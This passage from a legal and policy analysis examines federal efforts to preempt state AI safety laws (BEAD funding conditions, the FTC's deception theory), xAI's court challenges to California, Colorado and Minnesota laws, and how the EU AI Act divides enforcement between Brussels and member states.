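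In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, EPIC's director, Butler (2025), argued that the Justice Department has no standing to challenge state laws by itself and would have to join cases that companies bring. That seems too strong, since the federal government brought *Arizona v. United States* and won. But in that case it had a detailed immigration statute to defend, and it has no comparable statute on frontier AI. It therefore has to persuade a judge with arguments based on the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce or on rules written for other purposes.

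Commerce missed its March deadline and appears not to have published the list since. The delay also holds up the FCC, whose 90 days begin only when the list is published. There is no sign that the commission has opened the proceeding. An FCC standard would matter more to frontier developers than anything else in the order, because the California, New York and Illinois laws consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. It would also be among the hardest measures to defend in court because, as Butler points out, Congress gave the FCC authority over particular kinds of communications companies, and training a model is not a communications service.

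### The broadband money

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program has $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, expects about $21 billion to remain after it pays for the networks it has approved. States had hoped to spend much of this on "non-deployment" uses such as job training and telehealth. Under the order, a state with a law on the Commerce list would be ineligible for that money.

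Congress can attach conditions to grants, within limits that the Supreme Court set out in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5% of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which sold weak beer to 19-year-olds, sued and lost. The Court said that a condition must be clear when the state accepts the money, relate to the purpose of the program, and not require the state to violate the Constitution. It must also leave the state a real choice, which South Dakota had because it stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget.

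The pressure was much greater in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress threatened to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding if the state refused to expand the program, which covers health care for people on low incomes. That funding made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget, and the Court held that the threat was coercive.

States would probably lose if they argued that the BEAD condition coerces them. The $21 billion is a one-time sum worth less than 1% of the states' combined annual spending, though it matters more to some states than to others. New Hampshire has nearly $200 million at stake, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

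States have a better argument that the condition is unrelated to the program's purpose. Commerce must explain in its notice how a patchwork of AI laws threatens BEAD, presumably so that the condition passes the relatedness part of the *Dole* test. The condition in *Dole* was a minimum drinking age, which was related to federal highway money because drunk drivers make highways dangerous. It is much harder to see how OpenAI's duty to report an incident to California affects whether a rural home gets fiber. States could also object that the 2021 program had no terms about AI when they signed up for it.

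Commerce has a more basic problem, because Congress wrote the funding conditions in both *Dole* and *NFIB* but has written no AI condition for BEAD. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union made this point in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026). Butler adds that Senator Ted Cruz tried to enact such a condition in 2025, which suggests that Commerce did not already have the power to impose one.

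The administration can reply that Congress left NTIA wide discretion over the remaining money. A former NTIA chief counsel agreed that the agency has considerable discretion, but said it still needs legal authority for each condition. She was discussing state laws on affordable internet service, in ILSR's *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground*, but the same principle would apply to AI laws. Power to decide what states may buy with a grant doesn't obviously include power to exclude states for unrelated laws. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which could be very little.

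No court has had to decide the issue, because NTIA keeps postponing its guidance. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that days before the March deadline, the agency said it needed more time to review comments. In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected guidance within a couple of months, and in June NTIA's head promised it for the summer. The 3 September notice covered only a new round of network building. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that guidance on other uses, which must also name the states barred over AI laws, would follow later.

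NTIA wants to know what the new round will cost before it decides what to do with the remaining money. States received their lists of eligible locations only in November, at the start of a nine-month process (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*), so the guidance may not come before mid-2027. By then NTIA will have less money to withhold. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) quotes a telecommunications scholar who estimated that the round could take $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion.

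Every state is still waiting for its non-deployment money, regardless of its AI laws, so a state that repealed one now would gain nothing. California may have shown how a state would respond to an actual condition. In November it accepted its BEAD funding but disputed the administration's terms and said it still wanted to enforce its own net neutrality rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

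### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC was also late, voting 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC reasons that AI companies have claimed, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal deceives its users and violates Section 5. In the FTC's view, a state law that pushed the company to do so would not excuse the violation. According to the FTC (2026), a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

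Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants. The developer, worried about liability under a state discrimination law, adjusts the model so that it doesn't rank one ethnic group lower on average. If the developer hides the adjustment, the FTC could call that deception. If it prominently discloses the adjustment to buyers, it deceives nobody and obeys both laws. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC accepts that truthful disclosure can avoid liability. That concession undermines the claim that the state and federal laws conflict. The Florida growers could not escape California's avocado rule because they, too, could comply with both state and federal law.

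The FTC could fall back on arguing that state laws on AI discrimination obstruct the purpose of Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggest it might argue that these laws press developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully. A court would then have to find that the general ban on deception Congress wrote in 1938 has a purpose that overrides these state laws. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, thinks this unlikely and says the FTC would need to issue a formal rule under its especially demanding procedures.

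In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law with a policy statement, and that a company is more likely to deceive consumers by ignoring state AI laws than by following them. EPIC is right about the policy statement, which is not binding. A valid formal FTC rule can override a state law that conflicts with it, but the agency's power to make such rules is limited. In 1990 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC rule against state restrictions on optometrists because Congress had not authorized the agency to treat a state's own laws as unfair practices.

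The FTC's proposed statement on AI bias could even increase regulation of AI companies. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds that the proposal contains no serious argument for preemption but does contain a "fairly aggressive theory" of the FTC's own power over AI models. A developer could face a federal investigation for obeying a state law and state penalties for disobeying it.

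Broadband Breakfast described the statement as "proposed" on 29 November, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. Adoption would have little effect on the baseline safety requirements for frontier developers, because SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 do not require a model to give a false answer. They require plans and reports, and Illinois also requires audits.

### What the states did

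New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order. Illinois passed its law the following spring almost unanimously, with Republican support. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut went ahead with its AI bill, SB 5. Its attorney general had issued a memo in February saying that the state's discrimination laws apply to automated decisions, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026). He was one of 21 attorneys general who filed joint comments on the FTC's proposal.

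Legislators also introduced more AI bills, with EPIC counting around 1,400 by July 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025. Many of the new bills are narrower, but ABC News attributes this to governors having vetoed or derailed earlier, broader bills. Colorado did weaken its law, although the working group that negotiated the changes was formed before the order. The head of the state's chamber of commerce, who took part in the negotiations, told Roll Call in February that she had not seen the order get much attention.

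Utah's HB 286 is the state AI bill most likely to have failed because of federal pressure. A House committee approved it in late January. In February the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to the bill in a one-page memo that gave no legal reasons. The bill failed. The timing alone proves little, because more than 80% of state AI bills fail, by EPIC's count. Still, the White House had singled out one bill in a state that its own party controls, which makes some influence likely. It applied this pressure without using any of the tools in the order.

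The order can therefore discourage legislation even though it does not override any law. Legislators have to decide whether a bill is worth a quarrel with the president, which is harder for a Utah Republican than for an Illinois Democrat. Leaving the list unpublished may even help the administration for a time, because every state has to guess whether it will be listed and none has a decision it can challenge in court. But the threat weakens as deadlines pass. When ABC News looked at the order's effects in June, the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from any state.

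Even when executive pressure works, it mainly deters states from passing new bills. A developer must still comply with California's SB 53, and the executive order would give it no defense if the state sued it for failing to publish a safety framework.

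## Developers challenging state rules in court

A developer that thinks a state AI law is invalid can sue the official who enforces it, usually the attorney general, and ask a federal judge to block the law. xAI has brought such suits over laws in three states: California in December 2025, Colorado in April 2026 and Minnesota in July. The laws it challenged cover training data, automated decisions and fake nude images. None of them deals with catastrophic risk, as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 do, and no court appears to have ruled on those three. A challenge to any of the three would raise many of the same constitutional arguments, so the xAI cases give some idea of how courts would handle it.

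No court has made a final decision on whether any of the three state rules xAI has challenged is valid. The rulings so far concern preliminary injunctions, which block a law while the case continues.

### What a preliminary injunction decides

Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a company seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win the case and that it will otherwise suffer harm no later judgment could repair. It must also show that the balance of hardship favors it and that the injunction would serve the public interest. When a government is the defendant, judges usually merge these last two requirements, because the government's interest is presumed to be the public's. In *Winter*, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar off California because the noise could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits in dispute because the need to train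 sailors outweighed even irreparable injury to the whales.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a law is valid. A judge who gives the company a 40% chance of winning will normally refuse the injunction, but could still strike the law down after a trial. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge in the California case held only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief. The losing side can appeal immediately, so appeals courts often hear these cases before anyone has gathered much evidence.

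Companies can more easily show irreparable harm if they claim that a state rule violates their right to free speech. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court said that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly counts as irreparable harm. A company that objects only to compliance costs has a harder time, because courts usually don't consider lost money irreparable.

### When a state can make a company speak

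The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A law that requires a developer to publish facts about its models compels speech, and courts judge such laws by one of three tests.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and told them that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they could still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure because it was factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

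Other commercial speech usually gets intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980). The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without reaching further than necessary. Most other compelled speech gets strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, so much of the argument in these cases is about whether the speech is commercial.

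X, Musk's social media company, won such an argument in 2024. California had required large platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that the state was requiring companies to give their opinions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found this reporting requirement likely unconstitutional.

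### California's training-data law

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of training data that covers twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no size threshold and applies retroactively to models released since 2022.

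xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short summary that it said gave away no trade secrets. California argued that xAI had no standing to sue, but Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed because the state would not rule out enforcement against the company, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He then refused the injunction on 4 March 2026.

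Judge Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a model was trained on medical research. xAI argued that California's real aim was to expose supposedly biased data and so influence what xAI's chatbot, Grok, says. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and traced the language about bias to a labor federation that had backed the bill.

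The judge applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood. Evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the state asks for more than it needs. He also rejected the claim that "dataset" was too vague, partly because xAI had used the word throughout its complaint without difficulty.

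The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure. However, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force in the meantime.

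Forrest's question is difficult for the state because almost any fact about a model could interest some buyer. California therefore needs a principle that limits which facts it can demand.

### Which disclosures survived in the climate case

The Ninth Circuit had set some limits nine days earlier in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change.

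The court let California collect figures for a company's direct emissions (Scope 1) and emissions from the energy it buys (Scope 2). According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority reasoned that such figures "function like product warnings in capital markets." They are facts about the company's own operations that investors can use, so the majority treated them as commercial speech and found that the requirement probably passed intermediate scrutiny. It did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied.

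The majority blocked Scope 3 of SB 253, which covers emissions by suppliers, customers and other outsiders. The court considered these emissions too remote from the reporting company's own business for the disclosures to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. The requirement failed because companies would often have to rely on estimates and the figures had too little bearing on investment decisions.

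SB 261 failed for a different reason. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court regarded these as subjective judgments on a politically contested topic. It said California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

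The judges credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. But they rejected California's claim that the law was needed to correct misleading statements by companies, because the state had not shown that companies routinely misled people about climate change. A legislature that expects a lawsuit should therefore gather evidence for each purpose it plans to defend.

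The ruling is an unstable foundation for AI law because it concerned a preliminary injunction and the vote was 2 to 1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws entirely because he didn't think being useful to investors made company-level emissions figures commercial speech. The district court must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, California could lose the parts that survived.

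### Trade secrets

xAI also argued that AB 2013 takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides. The Court said that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it while a federal statute promised confidentiality, but not if the company had no such promise.

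When a law regulates property without seizing it, courts generally apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978). They look at the owner's economic loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. A developer's best precedent is a 2002 ruling in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of cigarette brands' ingredient lists. The tobacco companies had long kept the lists secret, and publication would have destroyed the lists' value.

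The Ninth Circuit was less sympathetic to drug companies in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), where it rejected the industry's claim that an Oregon law as a whole was a taking. The law required drug companies to explain prices to the state, which could publish even trade secrets if it found that publication served the public interest. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on free speech but agreed on the takings claim, because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public interest exception and companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy. PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade group, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision and complained that under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning a drug company could never win a takings claim.

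xAI's claim failed at an earlier stage because the company was too vague about its own secrets. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned its data in an unusual way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about its "generalizations and hypotheticals." xAI can fix this by describing its data to the judge in a sealed filing. It told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial list of sources could help rivals decide what data to collect, which is plausible for an unusual source but much less so for the public internet.

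The takings argument has another weakness as a way to block a law. The Constitution allows takings if the government pays, so the usual remedy is compensation, not an injunction. A developer can reply that nobody can fairly price a secret before competitors have used it, but the developer would first have to identify the secret.

### The burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. The Supreme Court has inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is the obvious constitutional basis for challenging a state rule that changes how a developer releases a model nationwide.

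In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a company grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them 31 miles away in California. Arizona ordered it to pack them in-state so that the boxes would show where the fruit came from. Complying would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The Court struck down the order and set out a balancing test, under which a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

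*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made this argument harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Californians eat a lot of pork but produce almost none, so farmers elsewhere would bear nearly all the cost. The Court refused to adopt a rule that would invalidate most state laws that in practice control business in other states. It also rejected the producers' *Pike* claim by 5 to 4, though the five justices disagreed about why. Some thought judges cannot weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections, while others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

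A frontier developer that sued over SB 53 would have to distinguish its case from the pork producers'. SB 53 affects a model's release in Ohio, but California's pork rule also affected pig pens in Iowa. The burden of SB 53 is modest too, since most of its duties are to write and file documents. A court would have to weigh that burden against the law's protection from catastrophes that could kill Californians.

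A developer would have a better case if state laws conflicted. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so drivers had to change them when crossing between the states. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. Developers don't yet face a similar conflict, because the California, New York and Illinois laws are nested and a developer can comply with all three at once.

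### Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was the broadest of the three laws that xAI challenged. It applied to "high-risk" systems that make or heavily influence decisions such as hiring and lending. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and inform their business customers about a system's risks. Those customers had to assess the system's impact, tell people when they used it, and let them appeal unfavorable decisions. The legislature had already postponed the act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026.

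xAI sued on 9 April. The Justice Department, whose AI Litigation Task Force exists to bring such challenges, then intervened and argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Two provisions of the act gave it material for this argument. The act covered unlawful differences in outcomes between groups as well as deliberate bias, which could encourage a company to adjust results by race. It also exempted systems that companies used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department could say that Colorado was pushing companies to treat people differently by race while claiming to forbid it.

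The court never ruled on the argument, because Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued. Even if the department had won, the ruling would have been little help in challenging SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, because the duties those laws impose don't depend on anyone's race or sex.

xAI's suit and the Justice Department's support for it can't have started the move to a weaker law, because the working group that negotiated the change had formed months before the suit. They probably did strengthen those who wanted a weaker law. Lawmakers also had a deadline, since the legislative session ended in May and the old act would have taken effect in June.

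Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users turn a real person's photo into a realistic nude or sexual image. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the state senate passed the ban unanimously, that all but one house member supported it, and that the civil penalty can reach $500,000. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, calling it an overbroad ban on speech and on tools of visual expression.

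Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to ask for emergency relief, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, paused the law while xAI's appeal continues. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons.

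The Eighth Circuit may have thought the ban too broad, or it may have disagreed with Frank about harm and delay. xAI told the court that its image tool already has "rigorous protections" against such images, which complicates its claim of harm. If those protections work well, the law would require little new from xAI. The company could answer that some users will always get around them and expose it to penalties.

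The Minnesota order is a poor guide to the frontier safety laws, because Minnesota's law stops people from making certain images, while the frontier laws mostly require disclosure.

### How the frontier safety laws would fare

The Ninth Circuit's recent cases allow some cautious predictions about California's SB 53. Predictions for New York and Illinois are weaker because other appeals courts cover those states. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has applied the lenient *Zauderer* test more widely, for instance to a Vermont rule that required labels on lamps containing mercury.

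| Duty | Closest comparison | Prospects against a free speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about each new model | Training-data summaries; Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Good |
| Incident reports to the state | Oregon's drug price reports | Good |
| Published framework: safeguards the developer uses | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Fairly good |
| Published framework: judgments about catastrophic risk | SB 261's climate risk reports | Uncertain |
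| Following the framework; Illinois's yearly audit | Ordinary regulation of conduct | Good, though publishing audit results involves speech |

Incident reporting is probably the easiest disclosure duty to defend, because the developer tells a state agency what happened with its own model and does not have to give a political opinion. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reads the Oregon case to mean that reports to government face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if they require a political or ideological statement. California also keeps incident reports out of public records, which weakens any claim that they reveal trade secrets.

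A published safety framework is more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Suppose a developer must explain how it decides whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its tests and the score at which it adds safeguards are facts about its product. But if it must also estimate the danger of future models, a court might treat that as the kind of prediction that led to SB 261's defeat. A developer that thinks fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated could also argue that the state is making it discuss its products in terms it rejects.

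California can argue persuasively that SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and methods, so a company skeptical of the risks can write a framework that reflects its view. A model's dangers also matter directly to businesses that buy it and to investors who might lose money if it causes an accident. SB 261's climate risk reports dealt with how the outside world might affect a company, whereas a safety framework deals with how the company's own product might affect others. The framework duty would therefore more likely than not survive, but a court could reasonably see it as closer to SB 261.

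If a court applied strict scrutiny, a challenger could argue that voluntary disclosure is a less restrictive alternative that already works, since the major developers published frameworks before SB 53 required them. California would have to show that companies leave out important risks or abandon their promises when no law binds them. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July might help the state show why the public needs the information, but it would not by itself prove that voluntary publication had failed.

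The trade secret argument against SB 53 looks weaker than the one against AB 2013. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why, while AB 2013 has no such exception.

### What a lawsuit changes

So far the California suit has not changed much about what AI companies disclose. xAI posted its summary while the case was pending. OpenAI also posted one, which groups its sources under headings such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. Popular AI describes xAI's summary as similarly broad. The appeal may not answer the important question of how much more detail California can require, because the Ninth Circuit only has to decide whether to grant an injunction.

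Litigation can also make the rules less uniform. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court said that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiff complete relief. xAI asked the court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against the company. If xAI won, OpenAI and Google might still have to publish their summaries until they also sued or the court struck down the law for everyone. Appeals courts can also disagree with one another, and only the Supreme Court can then impose one answer.

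Courts can block a law much faster than they can decide whether it is valid. Minnesota's ban was in force for about two months before the Eighth Circuit paused it. Business groups sued over California's climate laws in January 2024, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026), and almost three years later there is still no final judgment. In the AB 2013 case, the trial judge has paused proceedings until the appeal is over. Developers may release several generations of models before a court settles whether a safety law was valid.

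Judges are independent of the companies and paid by neither side. They can demand evidence that a developer would not volunteer to a legislature. Bernal, for example, asked xAI for specifics about its data. But a company chooses which law to challenge and when, and can drop the case if the state gives way. A court can uphold, block or interpret a badly designed safety rule, but the legislature has to fix it.

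A lawsuit threatens legislators most when they already have doubts about the law, as Colorado's legislators did. But Minnesota passed its ban almost unanimously after xAI had sued California and while xAI's Colorado case was in the news. Illinois passed SB 315 the same spring. California Political Review's *California is at the center of the corporate emissions fight* (2026) suggests that the climate ruling could discourage similar bills elsewhere, but the bills it lists in five other states had stalled before the ruling.

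A lawsuit may have more influence on how legislators write the next bill than on the law it challenges. The climate ruling gives them reason to require facts about a company's own models rather than opinions about the future of AI, and to rely less on disclosure. A rule that requires a developer to test a model or secure its weights regulates conduct, so it is easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a duty to publish a plan. If courts struck down disclosure laws, states could respond with direct safety requirements that cost developers more.

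## How the European Union divides authority between Brussels and member states

The European Union has already settled who may write safety rules for frontier models, a question that still divides Congress. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states and overrides national laws that conflict with it. Because the rules are mostly the same everywhere, European disputes tend to be about who enforces them.

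### How an EU regulation limits national rules

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonize national rules, which means replacing differing rules with common ones so that companies can sell across the single market. Some EU laws set only minimum standards, while others harmonize a subject fully and work like ceiling preemption.

In *Ratti* (1979), Italian prosecutors had charged the head of a solvent company because his labels left out details that Italian law required. The labels followed a European directive that Italy had failed to adopt on time. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that Italy could not punish him because the directive did not allow stricter national rules. Charles Riegel lost his catheter case in the United States for a similar reason.

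The AI Act mostly prevents member states from setting stricter rules of their own. Its preamble rules out national restrictions on developing, marketing or using AI systems unless the Act authorizes them. If France wanted to require yearly audits of frontier developers, as Illinois does, it would probably have to get the Act amended. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state ask the Commission to approve a stricter rule, but the state needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to its territory. A model used in the same form across Europe rarely creates a problem specific to one country.

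The Act also has the equivalent of savings clauses, which appear in the current text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act leaves national security to the member states and does not alter the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Member states may also pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. For example, Spain could probably ban supermarkets from letting a chatbot decide which employees to dismiss. Whether it could do the same for hiring is less clear, because a court would have to decide if job applicants count as workers.

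EU member states cannot enforce the rules on GPAI models themselves, whereas American states could sue developers under the FRONTIER Act.

### Who enforces the AI Act

Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. If the Dutch authorities suspect that OpenAI skipped a risk assessment, they can alert the AI Office but cannot fine the company.

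The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the product that people use. A 2026 package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 75 to give the AI Office exclusive authority over two kinds of system. The first is built on a GPAI model developed by the system's own provider or by another company in the same group. The second is part of a very large online platform or search engine. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

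If a Dutch start-up builds a tutoring app on Anthropic's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a Dutch authority supervises the app. If Anthropic builds the app itself, the AI Office supervises both.

National authorities still supervise some AI systems when one company makes both the model and the product. These are systems used in products such as medical devices and toys, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, along with certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. National authorities also supervise most deployers, the organizations that use an AI system in their work. The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the system's provider or belongs to the same group as the provider.

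A national authority that suspects a breach within the AI Office's jurisdiction can send the office a reasoned request. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the model, the AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

The rules for incident reports are less sensible. Normally the provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident to the country where it happened. For systems under the AI Office, the provider reports to the office instead, and Article 75 requires the office to inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system from a company based in Ireland injured someone in Spain, the office would have to inform Ireland, but Article 75 doesn't specifically require it to inform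 Spain.

### One hiring chatbot, several authorities

Suppose OpenAI sold a Spanish supermarket chain a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants, and also offered the same chatbot inside LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large online platform.

| Part of the product | Company responsible | Competent authority |
|---|---|---|
| The model | OpenAI | AI Office |
| The chatbot as sold | OpenAI | AI Office, because OpenAI also trained the model |
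| The chain's use of the chatbot | Supermarket chain | Spain's AI authority |
| Applicants' data that the chain collects | Supermarket chain | Spain's data protection authority |
| Data that OpenAI uses for its own purposes, such as training | OpenAI | Ireland's Data Protection Commission, as lead authority |
| The platform | LinkedIn | The Commission for the special duties of very large platforms; it shares other duties with Ireland's media regulator |

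If the chatbot posed as a human recruiter, the AI Office could act now, because the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine took effect in August. The stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, start on 2 December 2027.

Suppose that after that date the chatbot ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The AI Office could ask whether OpenAI had checked its data for bias. Spain's AI authority could ask whether the chain's managers had supervised the chatbot properly. Spain's data protection authority could ask whether the chain had let a machine make decisions that the GDPR reserves for people. An equality body could request documents through the AI authority. The AI Office has exclusive authority only over duties under the AI Act, so other bodies can still enforce other laws.

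Two authorities may punish a company for the same conduct. Belgium's postal regulator and its competition authority both fined bpost, the national postal company, over one system of discounts. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice said that EU law can allow this if the authorities enforce laws with different aims, companies can foresee the overlap, the authorities coordinate, and the total penalty fits the seriousness of the conduct.

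xAI's Grok shows the overlap in practice. The Commission opened a DSA investigation into X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Ireland's Data Protection Commission then opened its own inquiry into whether X had broken the GDPR. Since 2 December the AI Act has also banned systems that generate such images without consent. The AI Office can enforce that ban against Grok, though not for what happened in January.

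### The GDPR's lead authority

The GDPR has a different mechanism for avoiding 27 separate investigations. When a company handles personal data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If any of them object and the lead authority cannot reach agreement with them, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute.

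Ireland leads many of the largest cases because the companies involved put their European headquarters there. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* notes that OpenAI followed Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok to Ireland. A company can therefore choose its main regulator by choosing where it sets up, and one national office has to handle complaints from across the continent.

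Some of these cases have taken years. The privacy group noyb complained on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, that Meta was forcing Facebook and Instagram users to accept personalized advertising. Ireland largely accepted Meta's legal argument in its draft decision, but other authorities objected and the board overruled Ireland. Ireland fined Meta a total of €390 million in January 2023. Ireland's inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China began in 2021 and ended in April 2025 with a €530 million fine.

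The Irish authority concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority in 2025, 43% more than the year before, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. Big cases are complicated, and consulting other authorities takes time. The EU has since accepted that the system needs deadlines, and from April 2027 a lead authority will normally have 15 months to propose a decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases.

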